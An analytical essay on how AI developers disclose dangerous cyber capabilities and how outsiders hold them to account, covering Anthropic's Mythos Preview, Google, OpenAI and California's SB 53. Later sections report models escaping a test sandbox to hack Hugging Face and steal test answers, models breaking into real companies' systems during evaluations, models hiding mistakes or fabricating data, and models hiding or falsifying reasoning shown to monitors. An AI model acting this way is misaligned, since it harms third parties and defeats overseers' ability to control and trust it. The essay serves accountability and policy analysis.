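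Much of this work was under way before 7 April. OpenAI had started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February and was already offering selected organisations more capable or more permissive models. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, reported that OpenAI was finalising a similar model for a small set of companies. Two days later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a cybersecurity product instead, and a correction clarified that the product was separate from OpenAI's next general model.

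GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released later in April, is better evidence that a leading rival did not need the announcement to develop similar capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts the advances made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. Training and testing a model of that size takes months, so OpenAI can't have started because of an announcement made the same month, though Anthropic's announcement may have affected when OpenAI published and how it described its restrictions. OpenAI was closer than outsiders had expected. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point* had cited reports that it was about six months behind.

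### What Aisle's test measured

The security company Aisle, which runs its own AI system for finding software flaws, tested small public models on Anthropic's published examples within about a day. Its founder, Fort, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the models "recovered much of the same analysis".

Aisle gave the models a great deal of help in advance. In one test, it used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let a remote attacker take complete control of a machine. Aisle cut out the faulty function, explained that some of the data it handled came from the network, and asked each model to assess it for vulnerabilities. The models had no tools and did not have to search the rest of the program. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, the chunks of text that developers charge for.

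The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight models recovered the whole chain of reasoning, and another classified the code as secure. Some of Aisle's prompts contained hints, such as a suggestion to consider what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around.

A reader then pointed out that one of the models still reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Aisle ran six models three times each on the repaired code. Only one model called it safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. This weakens the result on the original function, because a model that calls everything vulnerable would also have got a perfect score there.

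The models did worse at the most inventive part of the attack. Mythos Preview had fitted a large payload into a small space by splitting it across 15 network requests. When Aisle described the space problem, none of the models proposed this solution. Several suggested plausible alternatives, but Aisle did not test them.

Fort acknowledges that the results are an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous search, but argues that a well-designed system would narrow down the code before giving it to them. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, objects that testing models on snippets with hints can't show that they would find the same flaws themselves. Aisle showed that cheap models can often explain a flaw once somebody has pointed to the right function, but its test didn't show whether they could find that function among thousands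 of files. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes another replication by Niels Provos, who used the commercially available Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 inside software that manages their work.

Aisle's speed also shows how an announcement narrows a search, since Aisle knew which flaws to try from Anthropic's descriptions. A rival developer can use the same examples as a ready-made test of how far behind its own models are.

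### Reactions in China

ChinaTalk found that few Chinese observers loudly doubted Anthropic's account. China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC worried that Anthropic's partners would fix widely used software first, while Chinese companies would have to find the same flaws on their own. A government that shares this worry has a reason to fund domestic tools even if it learns nothing about how Anthropic built the model.

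360 Security Technology, a large Chinese cybersecurity company, made the most explicit claim of influence. Quartz (2026) reported that its founder, Zhou Hongyi, presented two AI security tools in June and said of Mythos that such a weapon "cannot be held only by others". According to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*, Zhou estimated that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind the best Western ones, but said that China must not wait for them to catch up.

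The company had started well before June, though. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in April that 360 had earlier that year announced AI tools for finding flaws and combining them into attacks, and claimed close to 1,000 discoveries. Some of those claims are doubtful. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* notes that Microsoft credited one of the flaws to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea. Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich who analysed the announcements, thought the system's reasoning did not yet match that described for Mythos.

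According to Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026), Zhou said that copying the American approach would not work and that China needed a team of specialised agents. Zhou could compare 360's tools with a famous rival, Mythos, and perhaps make a better case for funding. But Zhou sells security products, so would have had reason to make the comparison whether or not Mythos had changed 360's plans.

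Chinese institutions took an interest too. Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026) describes a seminar on 16 June with nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms. At a closed-door meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to the model, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that US officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the request is fairly direct evidence that the announcement got the state's attention, and it suggests that somebody in Beijing thought access to the model would be more useful than the news alone.

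By August the Chinese developer Z.ai had its own model, GLM-5.3, to compare with Anthropic's. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, a June model separate from Mythos Preview. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 78.0%. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on 100 difficult exploitation tasks. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had never succeeded.

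American influence is clearest in how Z.ai released GLM-5.3. The company delayed publishing the weights by about two weeks for security checks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. It also reserved the most sensitive cyber functions for selected partners and verified users under a "trusted access" programme, the name OpenAI had used since February.

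It is much harder to say whether Anthropic's announcement made Z.ai's model better or earlier, because Chinese developers were already close behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them, whereas in 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. GLM-5.3 came out a little over four months after Mythos Preview and did not quite match it at exploitation, which is roughly what one would have predicted from that gap without any announcement. These numbers could easily hide an effect of a few weeks.

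Unauthorised or mistaken access would further complicate the comparison. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported a White House claim that an entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had been given access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the case involved a global telecom company and Anthropic had revoked the access. If any Chinese developer obtained outputs from the model, its later progress would be weak evidence of what rivals can do with news alone.

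### Flyorov and the missing papers

A developer can also reveal information by saying nothing. In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium can split spontaneously, was serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army when he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. As Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* recounts, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build one.

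Flyorov was right, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet scientists had raised the idea before. Maslov (1941) urged military use of atomic energy in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, relying mostly on research published abroad. Soviet intelligence was also reporting on the British and American project, so Moscow would probably have learned of it without Flyorov. The Wilson Center attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 and early 1943 to pressure from his scientists and to the intelligence reports. Even then, Igor Kurchatov, who led the work, had to plead for more support.

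Flyorov could learn something from the gap in the journals only because he knew what they ought to have contained. If an AI company published hacking scores with every model and then left them out once, its competitors would get a similar clue. They could infer much less if the company had never published such scores.

### The Smyth Report

In August 1945 the United States tried publishing under rules. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the War Department released a general account of the atomic bomb project by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. President Truman personally approved the release. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *The Physics-Bias of the Smyth Report* that he knows of no other secret weapon whose makers published a concise history within days of its first use.

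Smyth had been working on the report since 1944. Officials drew up criteria for what he could include, and the physicist Richard Tolman checked the final draft against them paragraph by paragraph. According to a table published by the Federation of American Scientists, the criteria favoured facts that readers needed for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole. Another factor was how easily others could obtain a fact, for example whether 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

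Another criterion covered anything that competent scientists could deduce from existing knowledge and the fact that the project had succeeded. Officials thus recognised that knowing of the success gave others information, and that some secrets had lost their value once the bomb had exploded.

*Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, Smyth's 1962 retrospective, gives two examples of what he left out of the report: the nature of the barriers used to separate uranium at Oak Ridge, and an unexpected property of xenon that nearly stopped the plutonium plant at Hanford from working. Both would have been very valuable to anyone building a bomb but of little use to a citizen trying to understand the project.

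Officials who wanted secrecy supported publication, as did those who wanted openness. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, considered a careful official statement the "lesser evil" because independent scientists were bound to talk, according to a first-hand account from 1945 reproduced by Ptak (2008). OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports* notes that Groves, in his foreword, told readers not to ask for more information and threatened Espionage Act penalties for anyone who disclosed more without authorisation.

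Smyth thought his report did little to help other countries build the bomb. Scientists around the world had known the basic principles before the American project began, and the bombing of Hiroshima, which he called "the great disclosure", showed that a bomb could be made. After that, he argued, any large industrial country with good scientists could eventually build one. He credited his report with informing the debate that put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Smyth was defending his own work, and he conceded that nobody could estimate how much other countries had gained from American publications or from spying.

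The comparison with Mythos Preview is imperfect because the use of the bomb had already revealed the most important fact before Smyth's report appeared, whereas Anthropic's announcement was the disclosure. The division Smyth describes still seems useful, since a reader can understand what a model can do and who has access to it without the details that would help a competitor reproduce it.

### Danger claims as advertising

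Rivals learn little from an announcement they don't believe, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also praising it. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that critics accused Anthropic of fearmongering. Founder Park imagined the company describing a threat and then selling protection from it, remarking that "collecting protection money makes money too".

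Cyber Zen Heart, a Chinese technology commentary account that ChinaTalk also translated, made a milder version of this argument. It accepted that Anthropic had real safety concerns, but pointed out that the company could have launched Mythos with ordinary benchmark scores. It argued that presenting the model as too strong to release also advertised Anthropic's pricing power ahead of a possible stock market listing.

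The usual reply is that withholding a product costs revenue. Anthropic could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone, but instead committed $100 million in usage credits to its partners and other approved organisations. If it had wanted only publicity, it could have issued the warning and sold the model anyway.

This is a reasonable point, but the sacrifice may have been smaller than it looks. Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. Claude had a large outage on the day of the announcement, so the company may not have had the computing capacity to serve a larger model to all its customers. Some customers would have bought Anthropic's other models instead.

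KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day it announced GLM-5.3 with a delayed release and restricted cyber functions. By late June, they had risen more than 2,000% since January as GLM-5.2 drew attention. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that investors reliably reward a company for holding a model back.

Anthropic's claims could be true even if it had a commercial motive for making them. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI point out that GPT-5.5 matched Anthropic's model on a range of cyber benchmarks. This weakens the impression that only Anthropic had the capability, but it doesn't cast doubt on the capability itself.

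If giving up sales makes Anthropic's warning more credible to the public, it also gives competitors more reason to believe the warning, and therefore a better reason to invest. They could more easily dismiss a boast that cost Anthropic no revenue.

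## What outsiders can do with public information

A credible announcement can be useful to rivals, but it can also help legislators, journalists and researchers hold the developer to account. This usually takes four steps. They learn a fact, such as a test result or an accident, and compare it with a promise, a law or some other standard. Then they ask the developer to explain any gap. If the explanation is poor, someone penalizes the developer, perhaps with a fine, a lost contract or a delayed product.

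If a developer says nothing, outsiders usually have no statement to compare with its conduct. If it publishes late, they may learn about a problem only when millions of people are using the model and it is too late to ask for a delay. Vague wording makes the comparison harder because the developer and its critics can read the same sentence in opposite ways. Even when a promise is clear, a developer can break it with few consequences if nobody has the power to punish it.

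### The missing figure in the Mythos announcement

Schneier on Security compared Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview to a highlight reel because it left out the false-alarm rate. The nearest substitute was that contractors agreed with the model on the severity of 89% of 198 reports. The main problem with this figure is that a second copy of the model had probably filtered out many bad reports before any contractor saw them, and readers can't tell how many. Sample size matters less, since the margin of error would be only about four percentage points if the 198 reports were a random sample.

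Suppose, hypothetically, that the model writes 10,000 reports, 9,000 of which describe imaginary flaws. If the filter catches nearly all the false reports, contractors could still agree with 89% of the ratings they check. The model's usefulness to another company would then depend on how well the filter worked on that company's software. In independent tests mentioned in the essay, models that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible ones in code that programmers had already fixed.

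The essay also objects to Anthropic's choice of who got the model first. Anthropic's partners mostly make widely used software, which such models know best from their training. The essay therefore predicts that Mythos Preview will do worst on specialised systems such as medical devices and regional banking software. An attacker who already understands one of those systems could supply the missing expertise, while most of the specialists who might defend it have no access to the model. The model's failure on a simulated industrial network is consistent with this prediction, but one simulation is weak evidence. Results broken down by type of software would help outsiders judge whether Anthropic had chosen its partners well.

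Critics would still have lacked a standard for judging whose infrastructure Anthropic chose to defend first. They could object to a private company making that decision, but Anthropic had not promised to defend hospitals before browsers, so they could not show that it had broken a rule. A developer can ignore a complaint like this without much risk.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Critics could quote promises Google had made. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in the assessment.

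Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Its head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a model card at the production launch. According to TIME, Google had by then given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics thought Google had breached its commitments. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release.

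A fuller version followed on 28 April. It reported significant, though not yet dangerous, improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned external testers without naming them. Transformer complained that for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had done any safety testing. If the results had been alarming, the public would have found out a month after getting the model.

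On 29 August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public could use it, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and say when they did their testing (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AISI had tested the model, but said it had given AISI the model only after the public release. It also told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis were among the other testers.

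In *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter, accused Google of violating the spirit of its promise to assess risks before deployment. That is debatable, because Google said it had run its own tests in time, and under the commitment, developers were to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The group's other charge, that Google had failed to explain the role of governments, is much stronger, because journalists had asked Google directly about AISI in April and it had not answered.

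The letter, or the press attention around it, seems to have got an answer that reporters alone could not. The answer came five months after the release, too late for anyone to use it to argue for a delay. The replies that Fortune and TIME printed defended Google's record and offered no timetable for future reports. The parliamentarians could embarrass Google but had no legal means to penalise it, because the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI.

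Developers could also avoid the comparison to some extent by how they labeled their models. Google called a model experimental even though it had a vast audience, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had a reasonable case, because its reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, but a promise does little to constrain a company that decides for itself which releases the promise covers.

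### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" safeguard

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out capability thresholds and the safeguards for each, and in February 2026 those commitments had legal force. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped some of the safeguards for that level, specifically those against a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research.

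*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a violation could cost OpenAI millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, the watchdog's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law sets such a low bar. A company can write its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

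OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and OpenAI's internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

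OpenAI handled uncertainty about cybersecurity and long-range autonomy differently. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, yet concluded that the model fell short. Both judgements may have been right, but the one about autonomy spared OpenAI the extra safeguards, and outsiders could not check it without better tests or access to the model.

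The California Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No ruling or penalty appears to have become public since. The critics had a published promise, a specific allegation and a law that carried fines, but the only result was a disagreement about what a sentence meant.

### After the Hugging Face intrusion

The argument resumed after a much more serious incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

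OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" threshold above High. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged to stop developing such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had crossed this threshold.

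Calvin asked whether OpenAI disputed that. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the threshold, but promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. Johnston thought the models met the threshold on a plain reading of the definition, but saw how OpenAI might disagree. The definition requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough.

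On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken state and federal law, "based on facts already in the public record". They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents and to protect whistleblowers. They also demanded that it stop tests that prompt models to attempt advanced exploits until it could show that it ran them safely.

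The attorneys general's letter is the clearest example here of public information reaching someone who can impose consequences. They relied on press reports, Hugging Face's technical account and OpenAI's own post, and quoted OpenAI's statement in the post that it had run the models without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Lawyers at other companies could reasonably conclude that being candid is risky. But OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI.

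According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report, Bonta opened an investigation into the company. The year before, he had signed a binding agreement with OpenAI that required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety. Bonta said his office had been involved "since the start", so it may not have needed the public account. An investigator can also demand records that no announcement would contain.

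In August, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its next model, Astra, though it still planned to release the model eventually. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI explained that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

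Publicity probably made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as before, though nobody outside the company can tell how much. OpenAI used the threshold its critics had been asking about, but the intrusion would have worried its managers even if nobody outside had heard of it, and the letter from 15 states had arrived about a week earlier. The company also said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. A clearer definition of Critical would help everyone, but the definition could also become looser, which would let OpenAI pass a test it might now fail. Outsiders will at least be able to compare the two versions, because OpenAI published the old one.

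### Four developers and one testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure had a more direct effect on a competitor. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in response, the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems installed it.

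Anthropic began searching for these incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement and gave the announcement as its reason. It might have found them eventually anyway, but this is the best evidence in these cases that publicity changed what a developer did. A confidential report to a government would have had the same effect only if officials had passed it on quickly.

All three incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a security firm that evaluates models for several developers. The tests used fictional companies, and at least one of their names matched a real company's web address. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. CyberScoop quoted an unsigned post in which Irregular blamed "human oversight" for the name. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google were involved in similar incidents.

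The public learned about the incidents in stages. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google confirmed its three incidents from May only after the Wall Street Journal had written about them.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber evaluations |
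| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and the affected organisations it can reach |
| Late July | Irregular's date for notifying the "relevant labs" |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
| August | The press links Irregular to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes a fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, wrote that Irregular had told all four developers in late July. The reverse seems to be true for Anthropic, which says it found the incidents itself and then told Irregular. Irregular may have alerted the others after hearing from Anthropic, but its public statement doesn't make this clear.

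TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* accused Google of keeping the matter quiet for months. If Google first heard in late July, it said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. It had told the three affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, so those who most urgently needed a warning got one. The delay mainly affected people trying to understand the wider pattern. Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models seems to show what AI can do, whereas one badly configured test environment looks like a problem with managing a supplier. With announcements spread over seven weeks, readers could easily mistake one problem for several.

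The supplier's mistake was only part of the explanation. In July Anthropic had described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. It withdrew that claim in September after closer analysis, judging that the models had dismissed good evidence that they were on the real internet and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

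Google also decided that its incidents were not a case of misalignment, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). It may be right, since Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. But Anthropic at first reached much the same conclusion, then changed its mind after studying the transcripts for several weeks. It also published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could check its analysis. Outsiders can't check Google's analysis of Gemini with only its conclusion.

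Anthropic also found its fourth incident because of outside scrutiny. While gathering transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate, it discovered a set that its first search had missed. One transcript in that set showed an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacking a real target in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised more regular reporting. Anthropic said it would publish findings about model behaviour under clear criteria for what it reports and when. A week later, OpenAI disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). These promises followed two months of bad publicity and were probably connected to it. Critics can compare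 the companies' later conduct with the promises, although each company wrote its own criteria.

### Warnings from unnamed employees

On 24 November outsiders learned of a possible danger that no developer had announced. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to control. Some had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the companies should stop training new models.

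The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was reporting one disgruntled person's view. But readers can't tell how many of the sources work at each company, how many have seen the test results, or what share of employees agrees with them. The claims about control don't specify a model, test or failure rate, so nobody can compare them with OpenAI's Critical threshold or with any of Anthropic's.

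This supports the sceptical reply that public claims create little accountability if nobody can verify them. Both companies could respond in equally general terms. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it had delayed training a recent model while it improved security. The article can't have caused that delay, since Anthropic was already describing it in its reply.

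Outsiders can judge a warning a little better when they know who made it. In September an Anthropic employee called Coxon resigned after four months, before any of his equity had vested, and warned in a post that drew more than 115 million views that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, backed him publicly and said that senior employees were more worried than junior ones, according to Fortune (2026).

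Coxon's sacrifice is a reason to think he was sincere. It counters the suspicion that talk of danger is advertising, but it doesn't show that he was right. Readers learned what people inside Anthropic believed, which is useful evidence, but they had no test result to examine.

Anthropic's own risk report in August gave outsiders more information to work with. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. The article also described an unreleased "Model 2" that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work. With these details, a critic can ask questions that Anthropic would find harder to answer with a general assurance, such as why several break-ins moved the estimate by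 only one step, or what monitoring covers Model 2.

The unnamed sources may still have done some good. People who fear for their jobs may not speak at all if they have to give their names. A legislator who has read Mills's article now knows to ask both companies about their unreleased models. The article also prompted Anthropic to repeat that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". Critics can quote that promise later, but they would need to know what Anthropic's internal tests had found to show that the company had broken it.

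## How laws and company policies divide findings between the public and governments

Legislators in the United States usually have no right to see the test results for unreleased models, even after reading that those models may be hard to control. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026), a Reuters explainer, reports that no broad US rule makes developers publicly disclose alarming new capabilities that haven't yet caused concrete harm. Publicly traded companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, but a test showing what a model could do is not an incident, so this rule doesn't cover it.

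Some states and the European Union have begun to write narrower rules. Under each set, some information goes to the public and some only to officials, which raises an old problem about secrecy in a democracy.

### Thompson's problem

Some government policies work only if they are secret. For example, police can't announce which house they are about to raid. But citizens are supposed to be able to approve or reject what their government does, and they can't judge a policy they don't know about. The political theorist Dennis Thompson set out this conflict in *Democratic Secrecy*, a 1999 essay that became a chapter of a 2004 book. Elections don't resolve it. *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* points out that voters can use an election to control a government only if they, or the government's rivals, have the information to judge its performance.

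Thompson answers that a government may keep a policy secret if it makes that decision publicly. A town can debate whether its police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars they are. The United States has often fallen short of this standard. Thompson notes that until recently even the criteria for classifying documents were secret, so citizens could not challenge them. Officials were also creating more than three and a half million new secrets a year, too many to debate one at a time, so in practice the public has to debate rules and categories.

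A legislature can openly debate whether developers should send the results of bioweapons tests only to a government agency, without anyone having to publish those results. But the public can't learn from that debate whether officials apply the rule well.

Thompson was also writing about governments, and citizens do not elect AI developers. His argument fits best once a developer has told an official about a finding, because the official's response is then an act of government. It's less clear what his argument implies for a company that has told nobody.

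### Shallow and deep secrets

In *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), the legal scholar David Pozen calls a secret shallow if the public knows that somebody is withholding a particular piece of information. He calls it deep if a small group of similar officials hides both the information and the fact that it is hiding anything. For example, an agency's photographs of detainee abuse would be a shallow secret if outsiders knew about them but hadn't seen them, and a deep secret if outsiders had no idea that the agency had any such evidence.

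People can challenge a shallow secret by suing for the photographs or voting against the officials who hold them. A deep secret is harder to challenge because, as Unredacted's *What is deep secrecy* (2010) notes, it is difficult to file a freedom-of-information request for something you don't know exists.

Most secrets lie between the extremes. Pozen places them by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they find out. He thinks many good arguments support government secrecy in general, but that deep secrets are much harder to justify. Deep secrets can have harmless motives, and his example is a surprise party that would be ruined if the guest of honour suspected anything.

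For some capability findings, the news that something is possible may be the most useful part to an attacker or a rival. Pozen's preference for shallow secrets conflicts most directly with Bostrom's worry about idea hazards in these cases. Anthropic and OpenAI chose a shallow secret on 5 December, when they said that their models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind online encryption but withheld the details. If they had told only the US government, the findings would have been a deep secret unless somebody leaked them.

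An intermediate case is also common in AI law. The public may know that developers must file confidential reports but not whether any of them contains bad news.

### What California makes public

California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, while giving public bodies some power to check.

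The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, safeguards and use of outside testers. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must also publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. The report has to summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, whatever the developer calls the release. If the law had been in force in March 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had been above the computing threshold, Google could not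 have delayed its model card for 22 days by calling the release experimental.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out more than a reader might expect. It requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
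- commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A model that makes a human hacker far more effective doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions, because the hacker is supervising it. The clause on cyberattacks covers only what the model does by itself, while the clause on weapons covers "assistance". Developers may report such help to hackers anyway, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview, but they have a weaker legal reason to.

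Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. The description seems intended to let readers know what kind of secret is being kept, but it is required only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so the developer can say less if the explanation would itself be dangerous.

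The rule also applies only when a developer removes something from a document, not when the developer left it out from the start. Because the law asks for summaries, a developer can legitimately leave out a lot. Anthropic's proposal for transparency legislation would go a little further by requiring companies to briefly identify and justify "any redactions or omissions".

### What California keeps confidential

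Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They send it every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know.

These summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act, as are incident reports and reports from whistleblowers. The legislature wrote in the statute that publishing them could endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. A California Legislature analysis calls the whole bill "a very light-touch approach", but the exemption does roughly what Thompson asks. Elected representatives created it in public, for a stated category of document, and voters can object to it.

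A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, even if the only harm is more than $1 billion of property damage. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that requires no actual harm. It counts if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

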